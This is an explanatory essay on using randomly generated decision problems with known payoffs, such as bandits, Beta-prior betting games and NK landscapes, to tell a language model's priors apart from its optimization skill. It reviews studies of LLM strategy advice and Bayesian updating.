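# Synthetic environments with known ground truth as probes of model priors

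## Why unknowable outcomes hide the difference between bias and skill

A synthetic environment is a decision problem that a researcher generates by a random procedure, so they know the outcome of every possible choice. Researchers give these problems to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn what the models predict or tend to choose before they receive any evidence. The method is most useful for decisions whose consequences nobody can check afterwards, such as those in business strategy.

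Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested AI advice on strategy in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, which appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in March. They gave seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, business dilemmas with two options each. The dilemmas covered seven tensions: exploration or exploitation (looking for new business or getting more out of the existing one), centralisation or decentralisation, short term or long term, competition or collaboration, radical or incremental change, differentiation or commoditization (a distinctive product or a standard one at low cost), and automating jobs or using technology to augment workers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports 15,000 simulations, while IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting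 the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports "tens of thousands".

On most of the tensions, the models almost always chose the same side, recommending differentiation, augmentation and the long term. Rewording the prompts, asking for pros and cons, and changing the company from a start-up to a conglomerate had limited effect. According to the summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, even detailed company descriptions reduced the leanings only modestly. Only exploration versus exploitation clearly divided the models, with ChatGPT tending towards exploration and others towards exploitation. When the question allowed it, models often recommended pursuing both options at once, which strategy scholars consider risky because it leaves a company without clear priorities.

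Romasanta and colleagues read the pattern as bias. They argue that online business writing gives words like "augmentation" positive connotations and words like "commoditization" negative ones, and that the models absorb these associations. McBride (2026) makes a related argument that both the good and the bad performance of LLMs come from their sensitivity to how often things occur in the training text.

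The researchers had expected varied answers from a model that attended to the details of each case. That expectation also assumes that the better strategy differs across the companies in the prompts, and that the prompts contain enough information to tell which strategy suits which company. Suppose differentiation is the better strategy for 80 companies in 100, and nothing in the descriptions identifies the other 20. An adviser who recommends differentiation to everybody is right 80 times, while one who recommends differentiation to 80 companies and low cost to 20 at random is right about 68 times, yet looks much more attentive. Adding some context may not change the best recommendation either. A detail three times as common among companies that should compete on cost moves the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of differentiation to 4 to 3, so differentiation is still the better recommendation.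 A detail five times as common would make low cost the better one. Nobody knows the real base rate, or how strongly the details in the prompts should count, so the same cluster of answers could come from a bad adviser or a good one.

The models may still be biased. According to the Duisburg-Essen summary, they preferred the long term even when short-term measures may be critical for survival, and they neglected cost leadership, which the strategy theorist Michael Porter defended long ago. Both are serious criticisms, but they rest on what scholars think such a company should do, not on what happened to any company. The models' split over exploration is more informative in one respect, because two opposite preferences can't both be the better general rule for the same set of companies. Either the choice hardly matters or some of the models lean the wrong way, and the study provides no way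 to identify which ones.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate among scholars of strategy, sociology and computer science, raises the same difficulty in several ways. Felipe Csaszar, who thinks AI can do strategy, says that the field has largely remained "a nonverifiable domain" and that AI will not learn it until somebody builds the measurements. Jessica Hullman points out that the usual methods for tuning a model to reason better depend on known right answers, and that it isn't clear what those would look like for big, innovative decisions. Teppo Felin, who thinks AI cannot do strategy at all, argues that models reproduce the average of past opinion, which would lead us to expect the clustering, and that strategic value comes from departing from that average.

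When outcomes are unknown, experts can grade the advice instead, but their approval may be a poor guide to success. Csaszar cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans from an LLM above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. But Felin cites work by Gius, who found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. Experts may also favor the same fashionable ideas that the models learned. Real outcomes, where they exist at all, come late and only for the course that the company took.

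Some researchers have used questions that can be at least partly checked. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar leaning in models that repeatedly rank AI first when giving advice on investment, education or careers. Its experiments then use quantities with recorded values, such as salaries in AI jobs and in matched jobs outside AI, and the number of degrees that AI programmes award. Records can show that a salary estimate is inflated, but that error doesn't prove that a career recommendation is wrong. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, went further and ran 34 models through Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which the player balances short-term profit against investment in emerging technologies. The simulation produces a result, but it is a widely used exercise set in a recognisable industry, so a good result may reflect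 a mix of recalled advice about the exercise, general business opinion and skill at the task.

### A problem with known payoffs

To separate bias from skill, it helps to start with the smallest problem that has all the necessary parts. In a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, a player faces several arms with different average payoffs and learns about an arm only by pulling it. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. The example here uses the paper's version without noise, in which one pull is enough to learn an arm's payoff, and lasts ten turns.

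The experimenter has set the payoffs and therefore has the *ground truth*, the payoff of every possible choice. That makes it possible to compute *regret*, the reward a player loses compared with the best achievable reward. Over $T$ turns it is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r(a^*) - r(a_t) \right),$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm, $a_t$ is the arm that the player pulls at turn $t$, and $r$ is the average payoff. Dividing by the regret of pulling the worst arm every time puts the score between 0 and 1, with 0 the best.

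A player who knows nothing in advance can try each arm once and then stay with the best. This loses 75 out of a possible 500, for a score of 0.15. Austin and colleagues report the same score for UCB1, a standard algorithm that isn't given the arms' names. If the player knows that the payoffs are 75, 50 and 25, but not which arm has which, they can stop searching once they find the 75, and the average score falls to 0.075. A player who also knows which arm pays 75 will score 0.

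All three players play as well as anyone could with what they know, but they differ in their *prior*, which is what a player expects or favours before it has evidence from the task at hand. *Optimization ability* is how well a player turns its expectations and the evidence it has seen into high-scoring choices. Someone who saw only the scores would think the third player was the most able, when it only started with better information. Researchers therefore often compare a model with an *ideal observer*, a mathematical agent that starts from a stated prior, updates it by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence) and chooses optimally. Even an ideal observer has some regret if it starts in ignorance, and a fair test shouldn't penalize the model for that part.

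The unavoidable part of regret comes from having to choose between *exploration*, which means acting to learn, and *exploitation*, which means picking what already looks best. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) shows how to divide regret between the two. The method stops the player partway and hands the game to a perfect exploiter limited to what the player has discovered. The exploration gap is the reward the exploiter still misses, and the exploitation gap is the reward it earns beyond the player's own return. In the paper's worked example, a regret of 12 divides into 3 from exploration and 9 from exploitation, so that player had found most of what it needed but failed to use it.

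An LLM plays such games in text. The prompt gives the options and the results so far, and the model writes its next choice. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during the game, so it can learn only from its context, the text it is given. If no text carries over between games, the model starts each one with the same weights and no evidence from earlier games, so an experimenter can test the same prior hundreds of times.

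### Changing what a prior could help with

Testing a model on one bandit is not enough, because it may guess right by chance. The experimenter therefore writes a *generator*, a random procedure that produces test environments from settings the experimenter controls. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, built one for two-player betting games with cards. The stored settings and an integer called the seed are enough to rebuild any game exactly. A freshly generated game is very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training text, so the model can't rely on a memorised solution. It can still use general knowledge of betting and bluffing, and Shadarevian and colleagues allow this because they want to measure how such knowledge transfers.

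The proposal, then, is to put the model in many generated problems with known answers, vary something that a prior could help with, and see what changes. For the leaning towards the long term, a generator could produce small worlds in which waiting for a later reward is best half the time and taking an early one is best the other half, with evidence in each world about which kind it is. A model that follows the evidence will do well in both kinds. A model that favours patience regardless will do well in one and badly in the other, and the loss will show up as regret. (Different priors can still produce identical choices, so behaviour alone doesn't pin a prior down.)

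Austin and colleagues ran a simple experiment of this type, changing only the names of the arms. With "Highest" on the best arm and "Lowest" on the worst, Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, had a regret of 0.00. Swapping those two names raised its regret to 0.79. With random strings as names, its regret was 0.16, about the same as UCB1's. So this model can explore competently, but mostly didn't when the names suggested which arm to choose. A test with only the helpful names would have made it look like a perfect player. The size of the effect clearly depends on the model, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret changed much less, from 0.13 to 0.27. It is also uncertain, because each condition had only ten runs.

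Three families of environment account for most of this work:

- In search problems, the model looks for the best input to a function that it can evaluate but not inspect (black-box optimization), or for the best string on an NK landscape, a random scoring of strings of N yes-or-no choices in which the value of each choice depends on K others.
- In bandits and random Markov decision processes, the model chooses again and again, and in a Markov decision process each action also affects which state it will face next.
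- In freshly generated games, the payoff depends on an opponent too, so the experimenter has to calculate what perfect play would earn.

The proposal applies to all of them, though what to vary differs. In search problems, for instance, Chen, Tan and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, 2026) fixed the number of evaluations and the scoring, and varied how much the model knew about the meaning of the task. Knowing what the task was about helped broadly. More specific prior knowledge helped less reliably, and its value depended strongly on the problem.

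### Beliefs and habits

"Prior" has two senses in this work. It can mean a belief about how the world works, such as that labels are usually accurate or that patient companies earn more. It can also mean a habit of choosing, such as repeating the first choice or taking the option at the top of the list. Suppose a model pulls the arm called "Highest", receives 25, and keeps pulling it. If the model trusts the label, this is sensible, since every other arm must give a lower reward. If the model tends to repeat its first choice, the label affected only the first pull. The regret is the same in both cases, but evidence that the label is false should change the first model's behavior and may not change the second's.

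A generated problem allows a direct check because the experimenter can put the true payoffs in the prompt. Beliefs about the payoffs can then no longer explain the model's choice, so a leaning that persists is a habit or a failure to read the prompt. Likewise, a model in the strategy study that recommends the long term because it expects higher returns should switch once the prompt specifies that the short-term plan earns more over the whole period the company cares about.

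There is decent evidence that such habits exist. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes how incidental features of the prompt, such as the order of the options, become stable preferences. It is hard to think of a belief about payoffs that would justify this. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) identifies a frequency bias, which favors the action that appears most often in the history, and greediness, which is settling too early on the best action tried so far. The paper also examines a "knowing-doing gap" by having Gemma2 27B write out the UCB algorithm, compute the UCB value for each arm, and then act. Comparing the computed values with the correct ones showed whether the model had miscalculated or had calculated correctly and then chosen an arm other than the one UCB selects.

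Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, separately measured a model's beliefs about its situation and the values it placed on actions, using grid worlds presented as text. They estimated the beliefs from the model's reports and internal representations, and inferred the values from its behaviour. The relevant information was often present more reliably than the model's behaviour suggested. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap in games with hidden information. Poor play is therefore weak evidence of a mistaken belief, at least in those settings.

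The gap isn't universal, however. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs with beliefs inferred from the batches of options they propose, and finds that the two agree well. This may be because a model can divide a batch among options in proportion to its beliefs, which it can't do with a single choice, but the difference could equally come from the models or the subject matter. An experimenter therefore has to test whether a model's actions reflect its stated beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes that a valid statement of belief should contain all the model's relevant information about the true state, so that once the statement is taken into account, the model's actions provide no further information about that state. If they do, the actions depend on information missing from the statement.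 Checking this requires the true state, which the experimenter has and withholds from the model.

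## What choices can and cannot reveal about a prior

An experimenter who knows every payoff can measure a model's regret, but can't yet tell how much of it comes from a wrong prior and how much from poor optimization. A small game shows how far choices can separate the two. The player chooses once between a safe option that pays 0.5 and a risky option that pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The generator sets $p$ to 0.2 in half of the games and to 0.8 in the other half. Before choosing, the player sees the result of one free trial of the risky option.

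Apart from random play, the player can follow four rules. The table compares their average rewards with those of a player who knows $p$.

| Player | Reward if $p$ = 0.2 | Reward if $p$ = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows $p$ | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Always safe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always risky | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Risky only after a win | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Risky only after a loss | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

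### Most sensible rules fit some prior

Let $q$ be the probability that the player gives, before the trial, to $p$ being 0.8. If $q$ is under 0.2, "always safe" is the best rule, because even a win leaves the risky option with an expected payoff below 0.5. If $q$ is over 0.8, "always risky" is best, and for values in between, "risky only after a win" is best. So three of the four rules are optimal for some prior. The exception is "risky only after a loss", which earns 0.18 less than "risky only after a win" whatever $p$ is.

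Statisticians call a rule *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. The complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work around 1950, extends the pattern in the game to decision problems in general. As *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states it, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules. The theorem requires the set of possible worlds to be compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges) and some technical conditions on the losses. Without compactness, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains, Bayesian rules generally don't include every rule worth using, and Wald had to widen the definition of "Bayesian" to repair the result. The prior may also assign zero probability to some of the possible worlds.

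*On Experiments* (2025) concludes that choosing an admissible rule is equivalent to choosing a prior and minimising expected loss under it. The models in the strategy study that recommended differentiation to nearly every company behaved like the "always safe" player, whose policy is the best one under some prior. Only a dominated pattern, such as taking the risk after bad news and avoiding it after good news, is a mistake whatever the player's prior. A choice that fits one prior usually fits a range of them. For example, if a player plays safe after a win, we can infer only that $q$ is at most 0.2.

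### Goals are as hard to pin down as priors

The complete class theorem assumes that we know what the player wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy (what the agent does in every situation). Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly cannot recover the pair from it. Any reward function will fit, because one can always define a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward is.

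Preferring simpler explanations, the natural response to such a seemingly contrived planner, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward together, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the agent has no goals and the planner just lists what it does. In the second, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does, and the planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. The third reverses the signs in the second, so that the agent does everything it likes least. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length with the opposite goal. For example, someone who wins every chess game may be a strong player who wants to win or a perfectly incompetent one who wants to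 lose.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation we would endorse for a human is much more complex than the absurd ones, but their argument for this is qualitative. Still, their main point seems hard to avoid. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, so the observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, about what the agent probably wants or how it reasons.

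The prompt in a generated test adds one such assumption by stating the payoffs and asking the model to maximise them. A model trained to follow instructions will probably adopt that goal, though it might still favour caution somewhat. The same argument then applies to priors instead of rewards. The planner is now the rule that turns a prior into choices, and even with the reward fixed, any prior fits the observed choices under some planner. Every estimate of a model's prior therefore depends on an assumed planner, which in most of this work is Bayes' rule followed by slightly noisy choice. An experimenter can test parts of that assumption but must still assume some planner.

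### Skill at search depends on the generator

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the no-free-lunch theorem, under which any two deterministic search algorithms that never revisit a point perform equally well, by any measure of performance, on average over all possible functions on the search space. No way of searching is therefore best across all functions, so an experimenter cannot compare every model with a single best method and ignore priors.

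Three inputs in a row, A, B and C, each with a score of 0 or 1, allow eight possible functions. A searcher that evaluates two of the inputs will find a 1 in six of the eight, whichever two it tries and however it reacts to the first score. Now suppose the generator never produces a middle score that differs from both of its neighbours, which rules out 010 and 101. On the remaining six functions, trying the two ends finds a 1 five times, while trying A and B finds one only four times. Trying the ends works better because neighbours in this generator tend to be alike, so a 0 at A makes a 0 at B more likely. The advantage reverses on 010 and 101, where trying the ends finds a 1 in only one of the two functions and trying A and B finds one in both.

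According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling any function's scores among the inputs always produces a function in the set. The paper also summarises proofs that the problem classes people care about are unlikely to meet this condition. These proofs support a common objection to the original theorem, that most possible functions are unnatural and would never come up. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) averages over probability distributions over functions instead of over the functions themselves. An algorithm that does particularly well under one set of distributions must do correspondingly badly under all the others.

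So the claim that a model can optimize is always a claim about problems from a particular generator. The better searcher in the example led because of what it expected about neighbours, and that expectation is a prior. If a generator gives every input an independent random score, the only search skill to measure is not trying the same input twice.

### Dividing regret into three parts

What a known generator adds is a standard of comparison. The generator's own distribution over worlds is the true prior, so the experimenter can compute the ideal observer that starts from it. They can also compute an ideal observer that starts from whatever prior best describes the model. Let $V^*$ be the average reward of a player who knows the payoffs, $V_G$ that of the ideal observer with the generator's prior, $V_M$ that of the ideal observer with the model's fitted prior, and $V_L$ that of the language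 model itself, all over the same generated games. Then

$$V^* - V_L = \underbrace{(V^* - V_G)}_{\text{uncertainty loss}} + \underbrace{(V_G - V_M)}_{\text{prior loss}} + \underbrace{(V_M - V_L)}_{\text{optimization remainder}}$$

The left side is the model's average regret, and the inner terms cancel. The uncertainty loss can't be negative, because nobody beats a player who knows the payoffs. The prior loss can't be negative either, since $V_G$ is by definition the most that anyone can earn on average from the evidence provided. (This split is separate from the division of regret into exploration and exploitation.)

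In the game with one free trial, suppose a model has $q$ = 0.1 and always plays safe. Its regret is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. The ideal observer knows that both values of $p$ are equally likely, acts on the trial's result and earns 0.59, so the uncertainty loss is 0.06. The remaining 0.09 is prior loss. The optimization remainder is zero because playing safe is optimal under this prior.

Now suppose the model has the same pessimistic prior but also a crude habit of repeating whatever just worked. It takes the risky option after a win and earns 0.59, so its optimization remainder is 0.50 − 0.59 = −0.09. The remainder can be negative because $V_M$ is what a player earns by acting perfectly on a mistaken belief, and a rule that ignores the belief can earn more. A remainder of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that tossed a coin between the two options would average 0.50 too, and the split would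 assign it no optimization loss even though it ignored its belief.

It therefore makes sense to also report how much the model loses *by its own beliefs*. With $q$ = 0.1, copying the trial has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.47, compared with 0.50 for playing safe. By its own prior, the model gave up 0.03, and this loss can never be negative. The experimenter also needs to learn $q$ from something other than these choices, because anyone who fitted a prior to the copying alone would put $q$ between 0.2 and 0.8 and conclude that the model was playing perfectly.

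A decision rule can also be designed to work without a precise prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a two-armed bandit to compare a Bayesian agent with one that doesn't assign a probability to whether its world is safe or risky. When most worlds are risky and the Bayesian agent has the correct prior, 0.99, the two behave almost identically. The experiments then change the Bayesian agent's prior to 0.01. This error doesn't affect the other agent, which doesn't use the prior, and the paper concludes that this agent has better worst-case performance. A three-part split with the prior set at 0.01 could well give such an agent a negative remainder.

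### Reading a prior from a switching point

To estimate a prior more finely, let $p$ take any value between 0 and 1. The experimenter now shows the player a series of results from the risky option, whichever option the player picks. The player has no reason to explore and should simply take the option with the higher expected payoff. A convenient family of priors for this is the Beta distribution. Beta($a$, $b$) works like a memory of $a$ wins and $b$ losses from before the game, so after $w$ real wins and $l$ real losses the expected value of $p$ is

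$$\frac{a + w}{a + b + w + l}$$

A player with a Beta(3,7) prior initially estimates the risky option's chance of winning at 0.3 and plays safe. After 6 wins and 2 losses, its estimate is 9/18 = 0.5 and it is indifferent between the two options. A player with a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), would have an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7 on the same evidence and would clearly prefer the risky option. Two models can therefore choose differently after identical results and both be right given their priors.

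Setting the formula equal to 0.5 shows that the player switches when wins lead losses by $b - a$, which is 4 for Beta(3,7). This switching point determines only the difference $b - a$, so players with the much weaker prior Beta(1,5) or the much stronger prior Beta(10,14) also switch at a lead of 4. The experimenter can separate these priors by changing the safe payoff. At a safe payoff of 0.25, the Beta(3,7) player starts with the risky option and becomes indifferent after two straight losses, when the estimate falls to 3/12. The Beta(1,5) player starts with an estimate below 0.25 and plays safe from the beginning. Two well-chosen safe payoffs are enough to recover $a$ and $b$.

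The scatter of a model's choices around the switching point shows how well it optimizes. A perfect optimizer with a Beta(3,7) prior plays safe whenever wins lead losses by less than 4 and risky whenever they lead by more. A real model will sometimes choose wrongly, and its mistakes matter more the further they are from the switching point. Under this player's own beliefs, playing safe after 7 wins and 2 losses lowers its expected payoff by only 0.026. Playing safe after 20 wins and 2 losses lowers it by about 0.22, and no small change to the prior would make that choice optimal.

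Early choices reveal the most about a prior, because its influence fades as evidence accumulates. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) measures this effect with an observer who works backwards from a simulated bandit player's choice probabilities but assumes the wrong prior variance for one of four arms. The observer's errors were largest in the early rounds and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds. Many short games are therefore better for studying priors than long ones, which mostly measure how the model uses evidence.

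### Strong priors and underweighted evidence

There is a limit that no number of switching points will overcome. Suppose that a player has the weaker prior Beta(1.5,3.5) and counts each result at half its weight. After 6 wins and 2 losses its mean is (1.5 + 3)/(5 + 4) = 0.5, the same as for the Beta(3,7) player who counts results in full. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers:

$$\frac{1.5 + w/2}{5 + (w + l)/2} = \frac{3 + w}{10 + w + l}$$

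The two players have the same mean after any data, so they make the same choices at every safe payoff. One is a perfect Bayesian with a firm prior, and the other is bad at using evidence. In the three-part split, the same regret would count as prior loss for the Bayesian but partly as a failure to optimize for the other. Their beliefs differ in spread, though. Before any results, the Beta(3,7) player gives a 9% chance that $p$ is over one half, and the Beta(1.5,3.5) player gives 16%. An experimenter who trusts the model's answer could ask for this probability directly.

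Psychologists have faced this problem for decades in studying people. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that *conservatism*, the tendency to revise too little, doesn't by itself show whether someone overweights the prior or underweights the evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an example in which participants updated their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. The apparent size of such a shortfall generally depends on how firm an initial belief the calculation assumes.

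One remedy is to state the prior in the instructions. If the prompt says that $p$ comes from Beta(3,7) and the model adopts this prior, it will switch at a lead of 4 if it counts evidence in full and at a lead of 8 if it counts evidence at half weight. But a model that ignores the stated prior and uses its own Beta(1.5,3.5) at half weight will also switch at 4, just like a model that adopted the stated prior and counted evidence in full. The experimenter should therefore state several different priors and check that the switching point moves as expected.

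Even then, partial adoption can hide underweighting. A formula from Grether (1980), which Shavit discusses, makes this easy to see for a choice between two hypotheses. It puts one exponent on the prior odds and another on the evidence:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

A player who picks the likelier hypothesis switches when the posterior odds pass 1, and that point depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, so halving both leaves every choice the same. Asking for probabilities as well as choices separates the exponents, because the probability a player gives before seeing any evidence depends on $\alpha$ alone. In some tasks, choices can reveal even less. Shavit shows that when people choose between two outcomes after seeing a single cue, the weight they put on how common the cue is cancels out. Their choices then contain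 no information about that weight, "not even its direction", whereas a numerical rating does.

Some small language models don't adopt a prior stated in the prompt. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models how often a coin lands on heads, then measured the probabilities they gave to heads and tails. Models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) generally gave heads 60–80% whatever the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better but still leaned towards heads. These were open models from 2024 or earlier with at most 12 billion parameters, so I wouldn't assume the same of current leading models, but this is easy to check.

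It can also be hard to tell a prior from a way of updating. Gupta and colleagues also showed models 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through, and fitted a discount factor that shrinks the weight of older flips at every step. A factor of 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating. The fitted values ran from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They conclude that models mostly go wrong through poor priors and that their updating is broadly sound. Calling the updating sound seems generous at the low end, since with a factor of 0.31 all the evidence together never counts for more than about one and a half flips. But a Bayesian who expected coins to change, as this one did, would also discount old flips.

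Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *BayesBench* with a fixed coin, comparing seven open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with an ideal observer that has a uniform prior. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, which could mean that they underweighted the evidence or had a strong prior that coins are fair. Larger models often overshot towards 0 or 1. An observer whose prior is that most coins are heavily biased would also overshoot this reference. With a Beta(0.1,0.1) prior, 3 heads and 1 tail give a 74% probability of heads, against 67% with a uniform prior, though the gap almost disappears by the test's hundredth flip. The prompt could also explain the overshoot, because it asked the model to predict the next flip. A model that estimates a 75% chance of heads would be right most often by always answering "heads". Its probability of giving that answer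 would then overstate its estimate.

One family of tests is meant to assess belief updating without knowledge of the prior. A Bayesian that expected its belief to rise would already have raised it, so its current belief shouldn't predict the direction of its next update. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applies this test to five frontier models choosing experiments. It corrects for measurement noise, which makes even a rational agent appear to overreact. The models' beliefs still moved too much, especially at the first step, and the paper concludes that they overreact to data rather than cling to their priors.

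That conclusion needs some care, because the property holds on average only if the prior matches the process that produces the data. For example, in the game with one free trial, the player with $q$ = 0.1 raises its belief to 0.31 after a win and lowers it to 0.03 after a loss. The real generator produces wins and losses equally often, so the player's belief rises on average to 0.17, which an outsider could have predicted. The player looks as if it overreacts, even though it has followed Bayes' rule exactly. With a generated problem, the experimenter can state the true prior and run the test again, which is much harder with real chemistry.

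### Fitting the world that the agent assumes

Neuroscientists have built a general method for this kind of inference, called *inverse rational control*. It treats an agent as doing what would be best if the world worked as the agent assumes. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) calls such an agent "rational but not optimal". The researcher defines a family of possible worlds with adjustable parameters, computes the best policy for each setting, and finds the setting whose policy makes the agent's actual choices most likely.

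Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried this on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, coloured lights give an unreliable hint about whether a box is full, and moving or opening a box has a cost. In the first box, food really appeared with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the simulated animal assumed 0.20 and 0.10. For the error that a wrong world model can't explain, they let the animal choose action $a$ under belief $b$ with probability proportional to

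$$e^{Q(b,a)/\tau}$$

where $Q$ is the long-run reward that the animal expects from the action. The temperature $\tau$ measures how often it picks something worse by its own estimate. The method recovered the animal's false assumptions and its costs from its behaviour. In terms of the three-part split, the assumed world gives $V_M$, and the temperature describes much of what is left.

Kwon and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement, with a simulated agent that steers towards a briefly visible target, and again recovered the parameters closely. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) adds neural activity to the approach. But a successful recovery shows only that the method works on agents of the kind it assumes. If a language model repeated whichever action appeared most often in its history, the method would still return a best-fitting set of beliefs, which might be meaningless.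 *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) loosens the assumption by also fitting limits on the agent's rationality. This helps if the limits are of the right kind, but each added parameter also makes it easier for two different explanations to fit the same choices equally well.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, fitted a related model to LLMs and people. In their task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has to identify the odd one out after 2 to 15 presses. The model starts from an ideal observer with a uniform prior and adds parameters for forgetting early evidence or giving it too much weight, for how strongly beliefs determine choices, and for preferring certain buttons regardless of the evidence. For all 38 players, the fitted models predicted new choices better than the player's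 own choice frequencies did, and simulations showed that the method could recover the parameters. When LLMs reasoned at length, they weighted evidence more evenly and their final choices depended more strongly on their beliefs, but their button preferences only partly disappeared.

Some of the ambiguities from the Beta example remain here. In the equation for the final choice, a preference for button A enters in the same way as a prior belief that A is the odd one out, so fitting the model can't separate the two. Halving the weight of all evidence and doubling the sharpness of choice also leaves the final choices unchanged. Guiomar and colleagues warn that the data barely constrain the memory parameter for players who choose almost at random.

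Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares LLMs that recommend flights with a Bayesian assistant at three levels: the best action, the probabilities of choosing each option, and the beliefs about what the user wants. It estimates the beliefs with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. If a model's choices matched the assistant's but its beliefs did not, a method that used only choices would not detect the difference.

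Another option is to move people between combinations of prior and cost that call for the same best behaviour, as Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) did in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. Someone who has only learned by trial and error what works has no reason to change after the switch, while someone who represents the prior and the costs separately has to relearn both and may behave differently for a while. The Bayesian account passed this test when people judged time intervals but failed it when they corrected for a rotated view of their own movements, although researchers had explained both tasks in Bayesian terms.

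## Search on NK landscapes and unknown functions

The risky option in the switching-point example had one unknown, its chance of winning. Many real decisions combine several choices that affect one another. NK landscapes are a simple random model of such problems, in which the value of each of N yes-or-no choices depends on K others. The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the model to study how genes interact in evolution. Daniel Levinthal brought it into management research in 1997, replacing genes with a company's activities, and strategy scholars have since used it to study how organizations search for better ways of doing things.

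### Building a landscape

A landscape with N = 3 and K = 1 is small enough to build by hand. Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019), in *Human search in a fitness landscape*, describe the usual arrangement, in which each choice depends on itself and on the K choices after it, and the end of the string wraps round to the beginning. The value of choice 1 then depends on choices 1 and 2, that of choice 2 on choices 2 and 3, and that of choice 3 on choices 3 and 1. For each of these pairs, the generator draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the four possible settings. Suppose it draws these:

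| Settings of the pair | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x_1,x_2)$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| $f_2(x_2,x_3)$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| $f_3(x_3,x_1)$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A string's score is the average of its three values:

$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(f_1(x_1,x_2) + f_2(x_2,x_3) + f_3(x_3,x_1)\right)$$

In the string 110, for example, the three pairs are 11, 10 and 01. Their values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, so the score is 0.467. The same calculation gives all eight scores.

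| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.867 |

A *local peak* is a string that scores higher than every string one change away. This landscape has two, 000 and 111. A searcher who starts at 000, makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements stays there, because all three neighbouring strings score less than 0.600. A searcher who always makes the best single change also ends at 000 from any string with exactly one 1, and so misses the better peak, 111, from half of the starting points.

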